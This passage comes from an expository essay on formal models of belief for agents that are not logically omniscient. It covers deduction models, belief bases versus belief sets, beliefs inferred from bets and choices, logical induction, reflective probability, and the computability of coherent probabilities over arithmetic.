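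Introspection raises the same difficulty. Smullyan's type 4 reasoner believes that she believes p whenever she believes p, so she eventually holds a belief with 500 nested occurrences of "I believe that". Haas thought people introspect the way they infer, on purpose and only as far as the problem requires.

Konolige (1984), *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, makes this picture formal. The agent has a base of sentences in some internal language and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules derive from the base. The rules may be too weak to derive everything that follows logically from the base.

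Suppose an agent stores "if it rained last night, the road is wet" and "the road is not wet", and its only inference rule is modus ponens. These sentences entail that it did not rain last night, but the agent does not believe this. It cannot apply modus ponens to the conditional because it does not have the sentence "it rained last night". To reach the conclusion, it would need a rule for inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". The agent's beliefs are computably enumerable, but they do not form a theory because they are not closed under logical consequence.

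Similarly, a chess player can know the rules of the game but have rules of inference that never let it derive whether White can force a win. An opponent that models the player this way will not conclude that the player knows the answer.

The deduction model assumes that an agent applies its rules wherever it can. An agent given the axioms of PA and a complete set of rules therefore again believes every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs are too long to write down. A modeller who wants to limit the agent's effort must write the limit into the rules.

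The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed measuring an agent's logical competence by how many nested quantifiers ("every" and "some") it can handle in a sentence. Jago objects that one fixed limit may not fit any agent. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow much more intricate reasoning about it than about a neighbouring field. She may even prove the theorem and then have trouble with a corollary that contains fewer nested quantifiers. A fixed list of rules has a similar weakness, unless the rules mention the subjects the agent has studied.

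### Belief bases and belief sets

Storing some sentences and not others also affects how an agent changes its mind, which is the subject of belief revision theory. The dominant model is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a closed set of sentences, called a belief set. Its main rival uses a belief base, which is normally not closed and contains only the beliefs that the agent holds independently of others. If someone believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, her belief set also contains the sentence "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but her belief base does not, because she has no reason to hold it apart from her belief about Shakespeare.

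Two bases can have the same closure and still lead to different beliefs after a revision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, p is "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q is "Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it".

| | Abe | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Base at the start** | p, q | p, p ↔ q |
| **Base after learning that p is false** | ¬p, q | ¬p, p ↔ q |
| **Belief about Ms Smith's vote** | She will vote for the subsidy | She will not vote for it |

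At the start, each base implies everything in the other, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. But Abe holds his belief about Ms Smith's vote independently, while Bob inferred his from her loyalty to the party. When the party withdraws its support, only Bob has reason to change his mind about her vote.

Defenders of belief sets can describe this case too, by attaching a selection mechanism to each belief set. The mechanism determines which beliefs the agent gives up when it must give up some. Abe's mechanism ranks q above p ↔ q, and Bob's ranks them the other way round. This works, but defenders must then concede that the closed set alone does not determine how an agent will respond to news.

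The closed set can also retain too much. Suppose an agent believes that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. To consider what would have happened on a toss, she removes the belief that there was a toss and then adds it back. Removing it forces her to give up "heads" too. In the AGM model, "heads" returns when she adds the toss back, because the conditional "if there was a toss, the coin landed heads" survives the removal. That conditional was in her belief set only because it follows from "heads". With a base that contains just the two original sentences, both are removed and only the toss comes back.

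The two representations differ most in how they handle contradictions. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, but there are many inconsistent bases. Parikh gives the example of people who agree that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal, but who will not agree that pigs fly. If we represent their beliefs by a base, we can see which few sentences conflict and repair the base by removing one. We can't do this with the closed set, because it contains every sentence and doesn't show which ones led to the contradiction.

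### Finding missed implications from bets

Nobody can inspect a person's base directly. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, the economists Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) show how to use a person's bets to discover which implications she misses. They start with a set of statements in ordinary language and the likelihood she gives each one, which her bets reveal. At normal pressure, "the water is above 150 degrees" implies "the water is boiling". A person who would rather bet on the first than on the second has not taken the implication into account, since she would win the second bet whenever she won the first.

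They apply the method to a well-known experiment in which subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who was concerned about discrimination. In one version, 85% of the subjects thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Suppose one subject's likelihoods are those in the table. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give two models that fit these likelihoods, each with three possible states.

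| | "Feminist" | "Bank teller" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **States where it is true, model A** | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| **States where it is true, model B** | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2 |

In model A, the three states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up in the normal way. Its mistake is logical, because in state 3 Linda is "both" without being a bank teller. Model B has no logical mistake, since "both" is true in exactly the states where its two parts are both true. But in model B state 2 has likelihood 1/2, while states 2 and 3 together have only 1/4, which breaks the rules of probability.

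We cannot tell from the bets whether this subject reasons badly about logic or about likelihood, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that the same is true for a large class of behaviour. In both models, however, she misses the implication from "both" to "bank teller", and knowing this is enough to predict her bets.

Someone may also miss an implication because she lacks a premise. In a voting experiment, a ball was either red or blue, and a subject and two computers voted on its colour. The subject won $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with some probability and otherwise red. The subject knew these rules but saw neither the ball nor the votes. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so voting blue is never worse than voting red and sometimes better.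 Yet even after 40 rounds, 80% of the subjects were voting red more than 15% of the time, the experimenters' threshold for not playing this way.

Such a subject need not be illogical. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a possible subject whose likelihoods obey every law of logic and probability but who does not believe "if my vote decides the outcome, the ball is blue". She reasons correctly from a smaller theory than the experimenter's. They prove that an analyst who knows enough of her bets can identify the largest part of the experimenter's theory that she understands. With slightly stronger assumptions about her rationality, the analyst only has to collect the statements to which she gives probability 1. (The likelihoods in both examples are hypothetical. The experiments recorded rankings and votes, from which nobody could recover a subject's whole theory.)

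### Beliefs read from choices

Most economic models begin with states and acts rather than statements, following Leonard Savage's account of decisions from the 1950s. A state is a way the world might be, described fully enough to settle everything that matters to the decision. An act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home has the consequence "wet" in states with rain and "dry and unburdened" in the others. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine both how probable she considers each set of states and how much she values each consequence. Her beliefs are therefore about sets of states, and an observer can infer them from her choices without asking her anything.

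The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a similar account of belief in general. In his account, a proposition is the set of possible states in which it is true, so two sentences that are true in the same states express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

One argument for reading beliefs from choices is that creatures without language have beliefs. Parikh repeats an example from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, in which a man and his dog, lost in a desert and thirsty, both run towards a mirage. It is hard to deny that they share a false belief. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars after bad experiences. If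 beliefs had to be stored sentences, we would need to find a language for the dog and the chicken.

People do have a language, and Parikh treats their answers as further choices. A person leaving home chooses whether to take an umbrella, and if asked whether it is raining, she chooses between "yes", "no" and "not sure". If she wants to stay dry, she will usually take the umbrella if and only if she says "yes", but logic doesn't guarantee this. If she says "yes" and leaves the umbrella behind, she may be irrational, she may be lying, or she may not know the language, and only further evidence about her can show which.

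Treating answers as choices also allows for bad reasoning, because a person can give any answer she likes. Parikh calls someone incomplete if she fails to say yes to a consequence of sentences she accepts, and incoherent if she says no to it. Researchers told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students answered wrongly, typically with 10 cents, although the premises imply that the ball costs 5 cents.

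The same is true of bets. Suppose Carol bets as if event X has probability 0.3, event Y has probability 0.3, and "X or Y" has probability 0.8. An opponent can stake $3 on X and $3 on Y, each to win $7, and $2 against "X or Y", to win $8. If neither event happens, the opponent wins $8 and loses $6. If at least one happens, the opponent wins at least $7 and loses at most $5. Carol loses money whatever happens, so her bets are unwise, but she can still make them. Parikh thinks such losses teach people some logic.

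### Belief in plans and belief in words

Parikh gives exact definitions for two kinds of belief, one for any creature with a plan and one for users of language. For the first, let π(P) be the set of relevant possible states in which an agent's plan P would work, and let ‖φ‖ be the set of relevant states in which the sentence φ is true. The agent e-believes φ if

π(P) ⊆ ‖φ‖,

which means that φ is true in every state where the plan would work. A dog that digs for a bone e-believes that there is a bone under the spot, because its plan succeeds only if there is. The observer supplies the sentence, and the dog need not understand it.

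Beliefs of this kind are closed under logical consequence. If φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true throughout π(P), then so is ψ. Parikh remarks that it is odd for creatures without language to be logically omniscient. They also e-believe every truth of arithmetic, since those are true in all states. Saying that the dog e-believes 97 is prime means only that 97 is prime in every state where the dog gets its bone, which attributes no mathematical ability to the dog.

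Closure holds only within a single plan. Parikh imagines someone who drives a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday, then forgets and arranges a meeting for three days later that the colleague must attend. The beliefs behind each plan are consistent, but the plans cannot both succeed.

Parikh defines i-belief for agents who use language. Such an agent has a finite stock of sentences, and her plans contain instructions of the form "if φ, do α, otherwise do β". She i-believes φ if she reaches such an instruction at a point where it applies and does α. His example is Lois Lane, who has invited Clark Kent to dinner and plans to ask him, if she sees him, whether he is coming. She sees Superman on her balcony. Superman is Clark Kent, but the sentence "I am seeing Clark Kent" does not enter her stock, so she does not ask. I-beliefs therefore depend on wording, but we can discover them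 by watching what the agent does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already drawn a related distinction, between belief and opinion. According to Jago's account, belief comes in degrees, obeys the rules of probability and guides the behaviour of animals as well as people. An opinion is all-or-nothing, and a person forms one by assenting to a sentence. A chicken may believe that going to the farmer is a way of getting fed, but it has not formed that opinion. Like Stalnaker, Dennett identifies a belief with a function from possible states to truth values. He expects a person's beliefs to explain which sentences she assents to.

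This division would allow a person's beliefs to be closed under logical consequence even if her opinions were not. Jago objects that it predicts the wrong opinions. Dennett's method for finding out what someone believes is to treat her as rational and work out what she ought to believe in her position. The method predicts that a first-year logic student who wants to give true answers will get full marks in her exam, because every correct answer follows from things she believes, but few students score 100%. A person's beliefs can explain why she assents to a sentence only if she sees how they support it.

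Dennett's answer is to begin with perfect rationality and revise downwards as the circumstances require. Jago replies that we often can't tell how far to revise. Suppose we know that someone believes p, q and "if p then q". She may have inferred q from the other two. Or she may have learned p and q separately and inferred the conditional, which is true whenever q is. The two histories require different abilities, and the list of beliefs fits both. (Abe and Bob present the same puzzle with p ↔ q, where only a revision reveals the difference.)

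### Equivalent sentences and sets of states

A true sentence of arithmetic is true in every possible state, so "97 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" correspond to the same set of states and express the same proposition. Anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 therefore believes that 97 is prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether it is true. If it is, everyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 already believes it.

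Parikh rejects two common explanations of our ignorance here. Lack of awareness can't be the reason, because we are aware of the conjecture. Computational complexity doesn't explain it either, because measures of complexity apply to infinite families of questions. For any single true sentence, some sound formal system includes it as an axiom and so proves it in one line.

Haas gives an example in which the difference affects behaviour. Suppose someone knows only that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared. That product is 5766 in every possible state, so a model that uses sets of states implies that he knows her number. But he can't dial it until he has done the multiplication. This should trouble anyone who infers beliefs from choices, because the person's choices change once he has done the calculation, while the set of states stays the same.

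Stalnaker replies that such a person is ignorant about words, not numbers. The person does not know which number the phrase "six times thirty-one squared" names, and in some possible states it names a different number. The calculation rules those states out, so the set of possible states does change.

But the problem returns for someone who understands the symbols. Suppose the student believes that each axiom of PA expresses a truth and that each rule of proof leads only from truths to truths. In every state where these beliefs about words are true, the sentence for each theorem also expresses a truth. So she believes each theorem to be true, however long its proof. To avoid this, Stalnaker allows one person to have several separate belief states, each closed. She might believe some axioms in one state and the rest in another, and deduction would then consist of putting the states together.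 Parikh's plans work similarly, since closure holds within each plan but not across plans. The modeller must then specify which belief state guides which choice, which is much the same work as specifying which inferences an agent has drawn.

Another reply is to divide propositions more finely, so that two sentences count as the same belief only when their equivalence is easy to see. Parikh objects that "the same belief" must then be transitive, so if one sentence expresses the same belief as a second, and the second the same as a third, the first and third must also express the same belief. But each step of a long proof can be obvious even when it is very hard to see that the first and last sentences are equivalent. What is obvious also varies from person to person. A chess champion may see 20 moves ahead in an endgame, while most players see very few.

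The choice of states also determines whether an agent's beliefs can form a formal theory. Some logicians take a possible state to be a maximal consistent set of sentences, meaning a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every belief set then corresponds to the set of states that contain it, and that the sentences shared by all those states are exactly the belief set. An agent whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA fits this scheme, since some of the states contain false but consistent sentences of arithmetic. If every possible state must instead contain all the truths of arithmetic, a consistent agent believes all of them, so by Gödel's first theorem its beliefs cannot form a formal theory.

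### Which sentence does the agent store?

Storing beliefs as sentences makes it easy to distinguish "97 is prime" from "2 + 2 = 4", but it also produces too many distinctions. An agent could store "Jack and Jill are here" without storing "Jill and Jack are here", because they are different sentences. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern defend this result in a passage that Jago quotes. They point out that people do not always treat the two orders alike, and that a program might derive one sentence within a time limit but not the other.

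Parikh answers that an agent with ordinary intelligence does more than look up a sentence. Suppose Lois plans to invite Jack and Jill if she sees them, and has stored "Jill and Jack are in front of me". When she reaches the instruction, she searches for the sentence she needs or its negation within the limits of her resources, which are ample for such an easy step. Similarly, someone asked whether she knows the time looks at her watch before she answers. How much an agent will find depends on her habits, energy and mood, so nobody can fix in advance which sentences count as close enough.

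It is also unclear which sentences are in the stock to begin with. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, observe that most people who can answer "Is Copenhagen north of Rome?" will say they have long known the answer, even if they have never considered the question. When they answer "Is 97 a prime number?", they are more likely to say they have just worked it out. So we count some sentences as beliefs even though they were never stored, and exclude others that also follow from what a person already knows.

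Kaplan and Schubert therefore define belief without mentioning what the agent stores. Each agent has a belief machine with two functions. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence, and returns the next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence, and returns yes or no after a finite time. An agent believes a sentence if ASK returns yes. The machine may draw some inferences as it answers, so an agent that has learned that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs can believe that Fido is a dog. The machine may represent information internally as sentences, diagrams or anything else.

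This definition brings the two accounts close together, since ASK corresponds to Parikh's question and both accounts rely on the agent's "yes". Jago defends sentences on similar grounds. Even if brain processes are not linguistic, sentences may be the right way to describe belief at the level where we explain what people do. He considers a person in London on Monday and another in New York on Wednesday, each of whom would say "it's raining". Their beliefs concern different places and days, so they correspond to different sets of states, yet the same sentence explains why each person took an umbrella. The definition is still hard to apply to animals, because nobody can ask a dog whether there is a bone under the spot. An observer can only choose a sentence on the dog's behalf, as Parikh does.

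If ASK must always return an answer, a student's beliefs cannot be exactly the theorems of PA. If PA is sound, it proves "this program halts" for exactly the programs that halt, so a machine that believed exactly PA's theorems and answered every question could tell us whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. An agent may accept all the axioms of PA and answer every question, but then its answers will differ somewhere from what the axioms prove.

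Kaplan and Schubert use their machines to explain how one agent can reason about another's beliefs. If two agents have the same kind of machine, one can simulate the other by telling a fresh copy of the machine what the other believes and then asking it a question. They prove that a "yes" from the copy is a reliable guide to the other agent's belief if the machine meets three conditions. Telling it what it already believes must leave its beliefs unchanged. It must be possible to reproduce any set of beliefs it can reach with a finite list of inputs, none of which makes it retract anything. The order of such inputs must not matter.

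In Konolige's dialogue, the first agent could have used this method. It would have told the copy the rules of chess, then asked whether White has a forced win and whether White lacks one. The copy would have answered no to both questions, giving the agent no reason to think that its opponent knows which is true, so the game can go ahead.

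## Assigning probabilities to sentences

An agent may have to bet on whether White has a forced win even if it answers "no" both when asked whether White has one and when asked whether White lacks one. The fourth position on belief assigns a probability to each sentence, which the agent can use to decide which bets to accept.

Suppose the agent can buy a ticket that pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic determines the digit, so the ticket is worth either $10 or nothing, and an agent that believed every consequence of PA would know which. An agent that has not calculated the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so it can assign each a probability of 1/10, which makes $1 a sensible price for the ticket. The agent can use the same probability to decide whether to calculate. If the ticket is sold for $1, buying it without calculating gains nothing on average.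 An agent that calculates first will buy only if the digit is a 7, so it has a one in ten chance of gaining $9, and calculating is worthwhile if it costs less than 90 cents.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Suppose someone knows a program but not its input, which depends on an unseen coin toss. Their uncertainty about the output is empirical, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it. If they know both the program and the input but haven't had time to run the program, their uncertainty is logical, and they can find the output just by thinking.

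The sentences an agent considers likely do not always form a theory, which is a set of sentences closed under deduction. For example, if an agent treats ten uncomputed digits as independent and gives each a 90% probability of not being a 7, it gives only about 35% probability to the conjunction that none of them is a 7. The set of sentences to which it gives at least 90% probability therefore contains the ten individual sentences but not their conjunction, which follows from them.

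### Coherence without omniscience

The ordinary rules of probability forbid the $1 price. Applied to sentences, they require that every theorem has probability 1 and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B cannot both be true. Probabilities that obey these rules are called coherent. If A implies B, coherence makes B at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its probability must be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

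The traditional argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, as Carol did in Parikh's example. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can trade tickets that pay $1 if it is a 7, selling them to the agent if it is not a 7 and buying them from the agent if it is. The agent's loss then follows from logic alone. The philosopher Ellery Eells considered it implausibly strong to require agents to avoid such losses, because only a logically omniscient agent could do so.

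The logician Haim Gaifman formalised coherence for sentences in 1964. In 2004 he proposed a version for agents with limited resources for deduction, in which the agent considers a limited collection of sentences and its probabilities have to respect only the logical relations it can prove. An agent that has not calculated the digit can easily deduce that exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true, so its probabilities for them must add up to 1. Giving each of them 1/10 is coherent in this sense until the agent does the calculation.

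Relaxing the rules in this way allows an agent to give each digit the sensible probability of 1/10, but doesn't require it. An agent that gave 3/10 to the digit 7 and divided the rest equally among the other nine would also satisfy every logical relation it could see. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier proposals that suspend a constraint until someone proves the relevant implication, because those proposals don't specify which probabilities to assign before the proof is found.

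### Confidence in one's own accuracy

By Löb's theorem, an agent whose beliefs form a consistent theory containing PA cannot fully trust its own proofs. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* (2011), the computer scientist Paul Christiano asked whether an agent could instead be 99% confident of its own correctness.

He expressed this confidence as a belief about calibration. A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives probability 80% are true. Let S₁ be "at time T, the agent believes A with probability p", and let S₂ be "at time T, the agent believes A with probability p, and A is true". The agent believes itself to be well calibrated about A if, for every p,

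P(S₂) = p × P(S₁).

When p is 1, this condition makes the agent certain that if it comes to believe A with certainty, then A is true. Christiano thought Löb's argument would then lead it to believe A with certainty, whatever A was. So he loosened the condition, requiring only that P(S₂) lie between (p − 0.01)P(S₁) and (p + 0.01)P(S₁), and asked whether a contradiction still followed, but he had no answer at the time.

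Two years later, Christiano and three collaborators proved that an agent's probabilities can describe themselves almost exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, adds to the formal language a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. The main condition is that, for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is thus certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two bounds.

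The hard case is a diagonal sentence G, "You assign this statement a probability below 30%." Suppose the agent gives G a probability of 20%. Then P(G) lies strictly between 10% and 30%, so the agent is certain that it does. This implies G, so the agent must give G a probability of 100%, which is a contradiction. If the agent instead gives G a probability of 50%, it is certain that P(G) lies strictly between 30% and 60%. This implies that G is false, so the agent must give G a probability of 0%, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value except 30%.

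The strict inequalities matter when the agent assigns G a probability of 30%. The condition then applies only to intervals with one bound below 0.3 and the other above it, so the agent is certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and certain of every tighter interval around 0.3. None of these statements implies G or its negation. The agent can therefore assign 30% to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to P(G) being at or slightly above 0.3. If the condition had used "less than or equal to", it would also apply to the true statement that P(G) is at least 0.3 and at most 0.4. The agent would then be certain that G was false, and the contradiction would return. An agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

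The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem. Each coherent assignment of probabilities makes certain statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" true. We match it with all the coherent assignments that give those statements probability 1, and the theorem guarantees that at least one assignment is among its own matches. The proof gives no method for finding such an assignment, and the construction is not computable, so no agent could use it to set its probabilities.

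### Sentences as traded contracts

*Logical Induction* gives a method of assigning probabilities to sentences that a program can carry out, by allowing the probabilities to change over time. Each sentence has a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the contract. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the main theorems without their proofs.

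1. A theorem prover for some theory, such as PA, adds to its list of proved sentences each day. Every theorem appears eventually, though perhaps very late.
2. Each day the agent publishes a finite list of sentences with a price for each. Any sentence not on the list has price 0.
3. A trader is a program that responds to the day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact threshold.
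4. On each day, we value the trader's cash and contracts under every assignment of true and false that fits the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed amount.

An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, that is, win without limit while risking only a bounded sum. This condition is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, because a bookmaker who has computed one digit of π can still win some money from a logical inductor.

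Suppose an agent keeps pricing both a sentence and its negation at 40 cents. A trader can buy both contracts for 80 cents, and since one of them must pay $1, the trader gains 20 cents each time. If the agent did this forever, the trader would exploit it. A trader could also exploit an agent whose price for a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, by buying low and selling high. So if no trader can exploit an agent, its price for each sentence converges to a limit, and the limits are coherent.

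Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover of this kind. For any one trader, it is possible to find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. Each day, the algorithm sets such prices for a "supertrader" that combines more and more traders over time.

Prices can become accurate long before the theorems are proved. If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if φₙ is not proved until long after day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced contracts and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, might come to trust the unproved ones. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the day-n price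 of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Calibration and self-trust

A trader can also profit from bad calibration. If 90% of the sentences that the agent priced near 80 cents turned out to be true, a trader could buy them all and gain an average of about 10 cents on each. *Logical Induction* proves a calibration theorem for efficiently generated sequences of sentences, each of which the theory eventually proves or refutes. If the agent prices infinitely many of them near 80 cents, the proportion of true ones keeps returning to about 80%. It need not stay there, because the proofs that would reveal a bias may take arbitrarily long to find.

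Prices for sentences about the agent's own prices behave much as they do in the 2013 result. For each n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". The price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to a woman whose friend has a brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, she will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. She should lower her confidence if it is above 80% and raise it if it is below, until she can't predict whether the scanner will show a value below 80%.

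An agent can also ask whether it will reason well in future. Its price for a sentence today is, in the limit, equal to the price it expects to give on a chosen later day. This is not yet trust. An agent that now gives φ 50% might expect to become certain of φ if φ is false and certain of its negation if φ is true, and its expected price would still be 50%. Self-trust requires something closer to

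P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the agent learns that it will later give φ a probability above 80%, it should give φ at least 80% now. This requirement is too strong, because φ can refer to the agent's own later probabilities. Suppose φ is "my later probability for this sentence is below p". If the agent learns that this probability will be above p, it should conclude that φ is false, not give φ a probability of at least p. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp test "above p" with a gradual one, whose weight rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. The inequality then holds approximately, with an error that vanishes over time.

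This favourably answers a version of Christiano's question, since the agent can expect its confident conclusions to be true about as often as its confidence indicates. Over PA, a logical inductor becomes confident that no proof of "0=1" will turn up within any computable number of steps. But its probability for a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If PA is sound, "PA is consistent" is such a sentence, so the inductor does not become certain that the theory it uses is consistent.

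### What a single day's prices guarantee

In the limit, a logical inductor assigns price 1 to exactly the theorems of its underlying theory. The sentences that a logical inductor over PA is certain of in the limit therefore make up PA itself, and its other limiting probabilities express how far it trusts the sentences that PA leaves open. On any given day, the agent has priced only finitely many sentences, and those prices may be incoherent. For example, it might give 100% both to "this program outputs 0" and to "this program outputs 1".

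The definition of a logical inductor doesn't restrict the prices on any single day. It only rules out unlimited gains, and bad prices on a finite number of days allow a trader only a limited gain. If we replaced the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, the agent would still be a logical inductor. Similarly, the theorem about digits of π only describes the trend of the prices as n grows, so the price for the 87,653rd digit on day 87,653 could be anything.

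A particular algorithm might do better than the definition requires, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and the known bounds on how quickly its prices improve are poor. It also does not choose which questions to work on, so it would not compare the cost of computing a digit with the 90 cents the answer is worth.

### When rational requirements conflict

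Campbell-Moore argues in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) that sentences about their own probability create a conflict between principles that each seem harmless. In an example she adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and she cannot fake her degree of belief. We can assume that Alice knows all this.

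Introspection requires Alice to be certain of what her degrees of belief are. If her degree of belief that she will be promoted is 1/2 or more, she is certain that it is, so she must be certain that she won't be promoted, and her degree of belief should be 0. If it is below 1/2, she is certain of that too, and it should be 1. So Alice cannot satisfy both introspection and the rules of probability. The example does not require coding sentences as numbers, so it is hard to dismiss as a trick of formal languages.

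In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie proposed that Alice should assess beliefs by considering only the outcomes that are possible if she adopts them. Suppose we measure inaccuracy as the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. If Alice's degree of belief in "I will be promoted" is 1/2, she is not promoted and her inaccuracy is 1/4. Her inaccuracy is 0.36 both at 0.6, where she is not promoted, and at 0.4, where she is. The best value is therefore 1/2. Since she is not promoted at that value, her most accurate degree of belief in "I will not be promoted" is 1. The two degrees of belief add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so Caie's standard requires her to be incoherent.

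Campbell-Moore shows that in other cases standards of this kind require an agent to have negative degrees of belief, or to give different ones to logically equivalent sentences. The accuracy standard and its betting counterpart can also disagree. She therefore rejects Caie's modification. In her view, Alice should judge possible degrees of belief by how accurate they seem given her current ones. She also suggests that an agent in Alice's situation should not bet according to its degrees of belief.

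The 2013 construction and logical inductors avoid the conflict by giving up exact introspection. Campbell-Moore also develops ways of interpreting the language that give up something else. One assigns intervals of probability to some sentences, so a sentence of the form "A or not A" can fail to have probability 1. In another, the agent has a set of probability functions instead of just one. A third keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but produces an endless sequence of interpretations, with no good reason to call any one of them correct.

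### Probabilities that a program can only approach

Assigning coherent probabilities to sentences of arithmetic is hard even without self-reference. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two demands of any logic of induction, that its language should be rich enough for science and that its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation.

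The Gaifman condition conflicts with the second demand. It requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has F. This is natural if the only objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that an agent that meets this condition and gives every theorem of PA probability 1 cannot be uncertain about any sentence of arithmetic. PA proves or refutes every sentence about particular numbers that a finite check can decide, so the agent gives each of these probability 1 or 0. If a finite check can decide whether a given number has F, the condition then gives "some number has F" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0. Alfred Tarski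 proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so no formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities and no algorithm computes them.

Gaifman's condition requires an agent to be certain that PA is consistent, if it is, because then no number codes a proof of "0=1" in PA. A logical inductor does not become certain of this, so it violates the condition. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) had shown that some probabilities meet a demanding list of requirements, but Garrabrant and colleagues report that this proposal has no computable approximation.

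Mercier and colleagues drop the condition and keep only coherence with what PA proves. They start with the theorems of PA and go through all other sentences in order, adding each one if it is consistent with the set so far and its negation if it is not. Giving members of the final set probability 1 and all other sentences 0 is coherent, and a weighted average of several such assignments gives intermediate values. No program can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with the set, but a program can treat it as consistent and revise the set if it finds a contradiction. The program's answer for each sentence eventually stops changing, so the probabilities are computable in the limit.

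No coherent assignment over PA is computable. If a program could calculate the probabilities to any precision, it could build a complete theory one sentence at a time. Whenever the conjunction of the sentences chosen so far has positive probability, it still does after adding at least one of the next sentence and its negation. The program could calculate the probabilities of both options with increasing precision until one was clearly above 0, then add that sentence or negation. It would thus generate a consistent set of sentences that included PA and settled every question of arithmetic, which contradicts Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

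Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability almost worthless for a finite reasoner, because the reasoner never knows how close the current value is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge. The criticism also applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. Its daily prices are computable, however, and many theorems about them concern their accuracy over a long sequence of sentences, which does not require anyone to know how close today's price for one sentence is to its limit.

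## Does reasoning about oneself require sentences?

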